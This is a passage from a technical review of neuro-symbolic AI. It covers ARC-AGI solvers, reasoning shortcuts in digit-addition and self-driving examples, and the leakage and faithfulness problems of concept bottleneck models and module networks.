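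GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. While playing ARC-AGI-3, it invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. The shorthand resembles a program in a small DSL, but no executor ran it. The network both wrote and interpreted it, much as a person does with algebra on paper. ARC Prize describes code execution only in a separate setup, where Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners. Its official scores are therefore best understood as those of an end-to-end network that uses symbols, similar to the networks in which McCoy and colleagues found symbol-like structure.

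Search procedures make it even harder to separate neural from symbolic systems. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to each puzzle, the defining theme of that year. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, replaced Python solutions with plain-English instructions, which a language model then carried out. He scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle. The loop around the model is a hand-written program, but counting every such loop as a symbolic component would make almost any AI product a hybrid.

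Berman also had a stronger language model by the time he got his higher score, so that score doesn't show that English works better than Python. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* provides a closer comparison. Berman's English version and Eric Peng's Python version both used the model Grok 4 and scored in the high 20s on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so Python's exact execution apparently made little difference there.

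Adding symbolic components seems to have made more difference in ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had language models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup.

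Only part of that gain came from the programs. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same model reached 38.3% on the public games just by keeping its reasoning and condensing long conversations. Zeng and colleagues also used a higher reasoning setting to replay every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The remaining gain is large but may not last. Less than two months after GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on non-public games without the program-writing procedure. This is the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*, except that the model had written the programs itself.

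Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools worsened the performance of its ARC-AGI-3 system, which also writes code. It credited the system's progress to better base models and the use of images. Tufa Labs later won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

### A solver without a neural network

Case and Danger took the opposite approach with AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress the examples, meaning short programs that leave few errors to correct. In the invented puzzle above, it would favour mirroring the whole grid over reversing only the top row, because the second rule needs an extra condition. Hand-written pattern detectors for basic concepts guide the search, which imitates evolution.

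AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%). It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost about 0.0035 cents. The 2025 competition winner, NVARC, a fine-tuned network with 4 billion weights, cost over 5,000 times as much. Every program AlexNot finds is readable. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the two systems together scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

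These scores come from different sets of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can study the public set. The live leaderboards use the semi-private set, which outside companies may have seen when ARC Prize tested their models. Scores on the private set decide the competition.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.3% |
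| NVARC | Private | 24.0% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Semi-private | 31.5% |
| Frieder's agents | Semi-private | 87.2% |
| Chen's 2026 winner | Private | 91.3% |
| GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% |

Case and Danger say AlexNot is on a par with the top three entries of 2025, but those entries ran on private puzzles that their designers could not study. The gain from combining the systems is also uncertain. It is 7.5 points if the baseline is NVARC's 24.0%, but only 4 if it is the 27.64% that IntuitionLabs lists for NVARC. Either way, AlexNot seems to solve some puzzles that the network can't, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found.

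A better network can achieve the same improvement. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard. Small networks that repeatedly refine a draft answer have done well on both ARC and Sudoku. The paper on one of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025.

AlexNot's strongest result is that a symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles with almost no computation, provided that people have already supplied the basic concepts. Case and Danger themselves don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

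### The intended rule, or one that happens to fit

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that reproduced every example gave the wrong output for the test grid. In about half of the affected puzzles, most of the programs that fit the examples still gave the right output, so a majority vote would correct the error. The 9% excludes programs that gave the right output by following an unintended rule, which is ARC's equivalent of a reasoning shortcut.

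In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such cases by asking language models to state their rules for puzzles in ConceptARC, a simpler set in which each puzzle illustrates one concept. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did and frequently relied on superficial features of the grids. Their accuracy therefore overstated how well they had grasped the concepts. These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result may not apply to current ones.

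Li and colleagues found indirect evidence that models and people solve the puzzles differently. Their models did better than people on the fifth of the puzzles that people found hardest, and worse on the fifth that people found easiest. Some rules are simple to write in Python but hard for people to see, while others are easy to see but hard to write in Python.

ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to succeed with a wrong rule, because a player who misunderstands a game wastes moves. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it had probably worked out most of the mechanics. Its notes are weaker evidence, like the written reasoning chains on CLEVRER. The programs it wrote in the separate coding setup are easier to test. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to predict the guards' patrols and another to check those predictions against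 the board.

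## Digit addition: right answers from wrong concepts

In digit addition, the designers supply the correct rule, but a system can still learn the wrong concepts. It can misread every handwritten digit and still get nearly all the sums right. This is called a reasoning shortcut. An ARC solver that fits every example with an unintended rule has a similar problem, except that its error is in the rule. Shortcuts threaten both interpretability and abstraction, because a readable trace or a reusable concept is only useful if the symbols have their intended meanings.

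### Learning digits from their sums

MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In MNIST-Addition, a system receives two of these images and has to give the sum of the digits. Each training example contains the images and the correct sum, but no labels for the individual digits. A neural network reads the digits, and a fixed rule adds them.

Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced the task in 2018 along with DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. DeepProbLog then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that produce the correct sum:

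$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{c_1 + c_2 = y} p(c_1 \mid x_1)\; p(c_2 \mid x_2)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the images, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are possible digits, and $y$ is the correct sum. Training adjusts the network to maximize this probability. The formula contains only additions and multiplications, so corrections can pass back through it to the network, as they do through the Concept Learner's executor.

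Suppose the correct sum is 3. The network's probabilities for the first image are 0.7 for 1, 0.2 for 2 and 0.1 for 7. For the second image, they are 0.6 for 2, 0.3 for 1 and 0.1 for 7. Two pairs of these digits add up to 3. The pair 1 and 2 has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the pair 2 and 1 has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is 0.48, and the first pair accounts for 87.5% of it. Since this is more than the 70% that the network gives to reading the first image as 1, training raises the score for that reading and lowers the scores for 2 and 7.

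The correction therefore depends on which reading the network already assigns the higher probability. If that had been 2 and 1, the same sum would have strengthened that reading instead. Other examples are needed to determine which reading is right.

Two digits give only 100 possible pairs, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. DeepProbLog reduces the computation by compiling the rule into a more compact circuit. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning shortcuts, places NeurASP, the Sudoku hybrid, in the same family of methods as DeepProbLog.

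### Six ways to read the even digits

The digits become ambiguous when the training data leaves out most of the possible sums. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* with MNIST-EvenOdd, a dataset in which the even digits appear in only four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12.

Let $x$ be the digit that the network assigns to images of 4. Since 4 + 6 has to make 10, the network must read a 6 as $10 - x$. Since 4 + 8 has to make 12, it must read an 8 as $12 - x$. The sum 2 + 8 = 10 then makes a 2 into $x - 2$, and 0 + 6 = 6 makes a 0 into $x - 4$. All five values have to be digits from 0 to 9, which restricts $x$ to the numbers from 4 to 9:

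| $x$ | 0 is read as | 2 is read as | 4 is read as | 6 is read as | 8 is read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Every row gives the correct answer to all four sums, but only $x = 4$ is the intended reading. The others fail when someone reuses the concepts for a different task. With $x = 9$, for example, a multiplication program would compute 4 × 6 as 9 × 1 and return 9 instead of 24.

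The odd digits appear in four sums (1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12), which also allow six readings. Combined with the six readings of the even digits, this gives 36 readings of all ten digits, 35 of which are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues count seven readings for each half, but the equations have only six solutions among the digits 0 to 9.

Trained systems do learn such shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and two methods that turn the rule into a training penalty. The semantic loss penalises a network for giving probability to concepts that conflict with the correct answer. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) replace true and false with degrees of truth, so training can gradually reduce violations of the rule. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision and recall. LTN scored 98.1% on sums and 0.3% on digits, and the semantic loss scored 99.3%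 and 0.2%. DeepProbLog scored 0.1% on digits and only 85.1% on sums, so it had not found a perfect shortcut.

In its best run, LTN used only three digits to represent all ten. Two of the 36 readings do this, one with 2, 4 and 6 and the other with 3, 5 and 7, and both get every digit wrong.

### Defining and counting shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts:

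$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct answers, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. $p_\theta(C \mid X)$ is the model's distribution over concepts for an input, and $p^*(G \mid X)$ is the true distribution. The first condition separates a shortcut from an ordinary mistake. A model with a shortcut already has the best possible score, so better optimisation can't remove the shortcut.

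The same paper gives a formula for the number of assignments of meanings that fit perfectly:

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}$$

Here $g$ is a true combination of concepts, such as the pair (4, 6); $\alpha$ is a possible way of reading combinations, correctly or not; and $\beta$ is the rule. The expression in braces counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The intended reading always adds 1 to the total, and every other reading counted is a shortcut. The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It counts only shortcuts that give each combination one definite reading, but a model can also mix several shortcuts.

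The number of perfect assignments can be enormous when one network reads both images together, because it can replace any pair of digits with any other pair that has the same sum. Four pairs add up to 3, and the network can read each of them as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possibilities for that sum. Multiplying the possibilities for all the sums from 0 to 18 gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ perfect assignments, even if the training data contains every possible pair.

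If the network has to read each image separately and in the same way, only the intended assignment of digits to images gives the right sums. For example, two images of a 3 must add up to 6, so the network has to read each one as 3. Marconato and colleagues confirmed the difference by training networks until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. When the network read both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the models trained with the semantic loss and all of the LTN models had learned a shortcut. When it read the images separately, none of the models had.

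The formula shows that shortcuts are possible only if the rule allows different combinations of concepts to give the same answer, the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong assignment, and the training objective depends only on whether the answers are correct. Gaps in the training data allow more shortcuts, because the rule then has to hold for fewer combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd, for example, contains no pairs of identical digits, so it has shortcuts even when the network reads each digit separately.

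Some rules allow an even simpler shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. If the rule is the main source of training signal, the model may never learn Q.

### Pedestrians read as red lights

Reasoning shortcuts matter more when a system makes decisions about safety. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because both lead to the same action, the car can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights without making a wrong decision in training.

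The counting formula applies here too. A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. The car may go only if there is neither, so it has to recognise that case correctly. It can classify each of the other three cases as any of the three and still stop, which gives 3³ = 27 assignments that always produce the right action. One of these is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. More driving data doesn't rule out the shortcuts, because all 27 assignments lead to the same action in every scene.

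The same concepts become dangerous in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency. If the system then classifies a pedestrian as a red light, it will drive on, even though the new rule is correct and the program follows it exactly.

The explanations are also misleading. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light. The trace faithfully records the symbolic reasoning, as it did when the Concept Learner answered a question about a cake after locating a dish, but here the error is systematic. Marconato and colleagues add in their 2026 survey that shortcuts undermine formal verification. A proof that the car always stops for whatever it classifies as a pedestrian does not guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians if it classifies them as something else.

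The survey also notes that shortcuts don't matter if the conditions of use stay the same and users only want accurate answers that comply with the rule.

There is a similar gap between action and concept accuracy in real driving scenes. BDD-OIA is a dataset of video frames with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "green light" and "obstacle on the left", and four possible actions. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone, it scored 71.4% on actions and 39.4% on concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score only to 60.5%, so some of the concepts are hard to recognise even with labels. The 21-point difference therefore indicates the effect of missing labels better than the 39.4% score does.

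### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In MNIST-EvenOdd, two labelled digits should be enough. If the model has to read a 4 as 4, then $x = 4$, which determines the other even digits. A label for 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way.

Reconstruction, which needs no labels, has a second network redraw the image from the concepts and from features that describe the handwriting style. This is impossible if the first network reads both a 4 and a 6 as a 5, so reconstruction rules out every reading that merges two digits. Of the 36 readings, two remain, the intended one and one that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. The swapped reading still gets every training sum right, because it raises one digit by five and lowers the other by five.

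Marconato and colleagues also tried a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often. The table shows F1 scores for the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Equal use of digits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
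| Labels and equal use | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

No single remedy worked. In theory, the labels leave no shortcut for a model that fits the data perfectly, but DeepProbLog with labels scored just 84.9% on sums. Training reached an imperfect solution that got even the labelled 4s and 9s wrong. Removing all the shortcuts therefore does not guarantee that training will find the intended concepts.

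On the driving scenes, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. Someone also has to label the concepts, and the left-turn labels were too poor for the model to learn left turns properly.

Training on several tasks at once removes the need for concept labels, but it requires a second rule and the correct answers for that rule. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a single product would be enough to determine the even digits. If the network also has to get 0 × 6 = 0 right, then $(x - 4)(10 - x) = 0$, and $x = 4$ is the only one of the six solutions that satisfies this equation.

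Marconato and colleagues tested this idea on a smaller dataset with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Trained on the sums alone, all three methods scored about 0% on the digits. One shortcut maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4, which gets every sum right and every digit wrong. Trained on the products alone, they scored between 38% and 78%. Trained on both, they scored between 98% and 100%. In these experiments, this was the most effective remedy that didn't use concept labels, but it only works if a suitable second task exists.

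### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found a way to make a few labels much more effective. Their network turns each image into a vector $z$. For every concept $c$, they average the vectors of its labelled examples to get a prototype $m_c$, and they classify new images by their distance from the prototypes:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

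An image close to the prototype for 4 therefore gets a high probability of being a 4. The rule can change an image's classification only by changing its distances from the prototypes, so the labelled examples influence every training step, including those on unlabelled images. In an ordinary network, labels affect the steps on unlabelled images only indirectly.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate the difference with a picture of a dog and a rule that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. The correction is about 2.0 for "dog", the closest prototype, 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and almost zero for "shark". In an ordinary network trained with the semantic loss, it would be about 1.0 for all four.

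They tested the method on rsbench, a set of benchmarks that Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues designed in 2024 to study reasoning shortcuts. The method used one labelled example per concept, which means ten labelled images for the digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it raised the concept F1 score from 4% with standard DeepProbLog to 96%. On Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of coloured shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%.

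This is a large gain for little annotation. The gain depends on the network placing images of the same concept close together, which is easier for handwritten digits and simple shapes than for street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on BDD-OIA. If a concept has no labelled examples, the method starts its prototype at a random point near the average of the other prototypes, so learning that concept depends more on the rule.

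### Symmetries in the rules

Designers can look for shortcuts before training by examining the rule. A rule has a symmetry if relabelling the concepts leaves all its answers unchanged. For example, swapping the two concepts in "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" gives the same rule, so no amount of data about stopping can distinguish them.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study which relabellings a set of rules permits. One test is to swap two concepts and check whether the answers still fit the rules. A task passes if every such swap breaks them. They proved that a task with no shortcuts always passes, but that a task can pass and still have shortcuts. In their counterexample, the values of three images must go up by one each time, with 0 following 2. Both 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0 fit, but swapping two values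 can't turn one solution into the other.

MNIST-EvenOdd is another counterexample. Swapping only 0 and 5 would turn 0 + 6 into 5 + 6, which gives 11 instead of 6. The sums are correct only if all five swaps happen together.

A more reliable check is to have a solver list every assignment that satisfies the rules. Takemura and colleagues provide one program that does this for one-to-one assignments and another that removes shortcuts by fixing one concept at a time. They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large sets of rules.

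Their definition of symmetry assumes that all concepts take their values from the same set, as digits do. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) shows that this causes problems when a task mixes colours, shapes and sizes. On a benchmark with CLEVR-like objects, Xu padded the smaller sets to make them all the same size. Under this analysis, symmetry could not explain 90.91% of the pairs of alternative readings. When Xu allowed a separate relabelling for each property, the figure was 0%.

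Xu also compared the theory with trained models that did arithmetic on handwritten digits. In ten training runs, models got the right answer from the wrong digits 94 times, always when multiplying by zero. If one digit is 0, misreading the other doesn't change the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead.

Ordinary misreadings explain most of these cases. At the models' usual error rates, random mistakes would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run, and Xu observed 9.4. Under one version of the theory, twelve other answers also had ambiguous readings, but the models learned no shortcuts for them. A rule's symmetries therefore show where shortcuts are possible but don't predict whether a model will learn them.

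### Models that report their uncertainty

If the data don't determine what a concept means, a model could at least express the uncertainty in its probabilities. When six readings of the even digits fit the data equally well, the model should assign each digit from 4 to 9 a probability of one sixth for an image of a 4.

DeepProbLog can't do this without getting sums wrong, because its network assigns probabilities to each image independently. If it treats a 4 as equally likely to be any digit from 4 to 9, and a 6 as equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 6, the two readings add up to 10 only one time in six. Training therefore pushes the network towards a single reading, even though others fit the data equally well. Emile van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025 that this independence assumption keeps a model's probabilities from reflecting that it may have learned a shortcut.

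One solution is to combine several models that all get the sums right but have learned different readings of the digits. The concepts on which they disagree are unreliable. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one model. It finds the symmetries of the rule and averages the network's output over them. If the car's network gives a red light a probability of 100% and a pedestrian 0%, averaging over the swap gives each concept a probability of 50%.

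These methods need no concept labels, but they don't recover the intended meanings. They are mainly useful for showing where labels would help. Takemura and colleagues suggest labelling the concept on which the remaining readings differ most, then repeating. A digit label has ten possible values, so one label can't always single out one of 36 readings, but two can. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for 4 and 9 are enough to identify the right reading, although training still has to find it.

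### When the intended meanings are recoverable

The intended concepts can be recovered from answers alone if no other assignment of concepts fits the rule and the training data. Marconato and colleagues' survey reports that, for methods such as DeepProbLog, ruling out every shortcut that assigns concepts with certainty also rules out all mixtures of those shortcuts. Any model that fits the answers perfectly must then have learned the intended concepts.

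Right answers guarantee right concepts if each answer can come from only one combination of concepts. Few useful rules meet this condition, because most reduce many situations to a few decisions.

A more practical condition applies when the same network reads each part of the input separately. It is enough that repeating a concept gives a different answer for each concept, and that the training data include these repetitions. Addition meets the first requirement because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on have different sums. The rule "are these two bits different?" does not, because the answer is no for two 0s and also for two 1s, so a network can swap 0 and 1 without making a mistake. MNIST-EvenOdd doesn't meet the second requirement because it has no such repetitions.

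Kaifu Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under this condition, the concept error shrinks along with the answer error:

$$\text{concept error} \le O\big((\text{answer error})^{1/k}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of parts, and $O$ means "up to a constant factor". For two digits, the bound is the square root of the error rate on sums, so a system that gets 1% of sums wrong could misread around 10% of the digits, or more if the constant is large. The guarantee weakens as $k$ grows.

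These conditions help explain why the Concept Learner recognised object properties with about 99% accuracy without labels for them. The answer to a CLEVR question such as "What color is the cube?" is the name of a concept, so a system that confused red with blue would answer incorrectly. The same concepts appear in questions about counting and comparing, which has much the same effect as training on several tasks. A hybrid that learns only from sums or driving decisions gets much less information about what its concepts mean.

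## Do named concepts help people understand a model?

Concept bottleneck models train on labelled concepts, so they avoid the problem of learning digits from sums alone. A network predicts concepts such as "red wing" or "bone spur", and a simple second stage predicts the answer from them. Researchers have tested these models with people, but have rarely done the same for systems that run programs. In a 2026 study of 705 people, those who saw a model's concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw only its answer.

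"Interpretable" can mean that the trace matches the computation, that the concepts match their names, or that the explanation helps people make better decisions. A system can have one of these properties without the others. The car that classified pedestrians as red lights had a trace that matched its computation, but its concepts did not match their names.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert almost any image network to this design. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept's label:

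$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The network $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat{c}$, and the second stage $f$ turns the scores into an answer $\hat{y}$. $f$ is a small network or a single layer of weights, not a hand-written program. The designers supply the concepts and their labels, but $f$ learns how the concepts determine the answer.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two stages in three different ways:

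| Training | Knee grade: root mean square error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: $f$ learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential: $f$ learns from the predictions of a finished $g$ | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint: $f$ and $g$ learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task but not on the knee task. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the knee grade, so the concepts suit that task unusually well. The sequential model also matched the standard network on knees with about a quarter of the data, although each X-ray came with ten extra labels. It had no such advantage on birds.

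The concepts made the bird models more robust to background changes. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint model in 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training.

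The design's main attraction is that a user can correct a concept and get a new answer. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after several groups of attributes were corrected. A program, not a person, made these corrections by copying the true values from the dataset. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because those results depend on experts never misidentifying a concept.

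The effect of correcting concepts also depends on how the model was trained. In one joint model trained with little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

### Scores that carry extra information

A concept score can contain information about the answer that the concept itself does not, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The task was to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help. The second stage should have done no better than chance (50%), but it was right 69% of the time.

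It could do this because the scores were probabilities. Suppose a typical 9, which looks a little like a 4, gets a score of 0.08 for "is a 4", and a typical 2 gets 0.01. Both scores mean "no", but the second stage can learn that a score near 0.08 suggests an odd digit. The concept network's scores reflected how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5. It had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so that task could not have trained it to pass on this extra information.

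Joint training also gives models an incentive to encode information beyond the named concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested knee X-ray models with just one concept each. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models, which had to predict the concept from the X-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as a joint model with all ten concepts (0.42). Since they outperformed the predictor given the true value, their concept outputs must have carried other information from the X-ray. For most concepts, models whose stages were trained separately had errors close to those of the predictor given the true value.

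Leakage makes explanations misleading. If a score for "bone spur" also encodes the overall severity of the arthritis, a large weight on it doesn't show that bone spurs themselves matter that much. Mahinpei and colleagues found this in an artificial task with three equally important concepts, where a leaky model made one seem more important than it was.

### Measuring and repairing the leaks

Leakage has a formal definition in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the answer if

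$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of concept $i$, $C_i$ is its true value and $Y$ is the correct answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average difference between the two sides for four designs. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for the leakiest design, ProbCBM. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but that is because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Low leakage therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the answer.

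Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels then carry no information about the images or the answers, so the accuracy of a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should drop to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its new model showed no sign of leakage in this kind of test, while a model whose concepts came from pretrained networks instead of human labels leaked strongly.

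The simplest repair is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy was high with probabilities but fell to about 50% with rounded scores, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an image, since twenty of them have about a million possible combinations.

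Rounding also removes information that the model may need. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. With only 22 bird attributes, such a model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model that could also pass on 500 unnamed numbers was correct 73.3% of the time, and it predicted the attributes about as well.

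Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model to give the right answer when the true values replaced all its concept scores. For each species, this model and the one without leakage then shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the model without leakage. The named concepts therefore kept much the same role, but they don't explain the extra 26 points of accuracy, which come from the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but prefers it to an equally partial explanation from a less accurate model.

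However, people seldom correct every concept, and correcting only some can make the answer worse. For example, a knee grade might depend on the sum of two concepts. If the model overestimates one and underestimates the other by the same amount, the errors cancel, and correcting only one makes the grade wrong. Unnamed numbers add to the problem, because the second stage can learn to rely on how they combine with the model's usual mistakes.

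Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this happens by correcting 50 bird attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained by Espinosa Zarlenga's method, 91.2% of these sequences included a point at which the average error measure was higher than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for harmful corrections reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst harm by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm was small, but a user still couldn't assume that each correction would help.

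### Modules that don't do what their labels say

In a concept bottleneck model without a side channel, the answer depends only on the listed scores. Neural module networks, which run a program with learned parts, don't guarantee that each part does what its label describes. A module labelled "find dogs" can produce something else while a later module makes up for it.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. Their network had to decide whether a sentence such as "All the dogs are black" was true of a pair of photographs. They gave it the correct programs, marked the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples, and scored each module's output with F1. The best possible score was 0.89, because the object detector's boxes didn't always match the marked ones.

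| Version of the module network | Correct answers | F1 for the modules' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module, pretrained modules and isolated words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version was the least faithful. Its counting module had access to the image features, so it could find and filter objects itself, and training did little to make the earlier modules learn their intended tasks. The second version counts by simple addition, as the Concept Learner does, which gives the earlier modules clearer feedback.

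The representations of individual words also carried too much information about the rest of the sentence. When asked to find llamas, one network selected none, probably because its representation of "llamas" reflected the word "eating", and no llama in the picture was eating. In the third version, each module received only the words it needed, and the modules for finding and filtering had been trained on labelled objects. This version still fell well short of 0.89.

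Faithful modules did not generalise better to new kinds of sentence about photographs, but they did help in one test with questions about written passages. The network was trained on "maximum" and "greater than", then tested on "minimum" and "less than". Training the modules on their intended outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100.

A hand-written executor avoids this problem, because its operations do exactly what the designers wrote.

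### Experiments with people

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran the 705-person study. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told apart two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The groups received different kinds of help:

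| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
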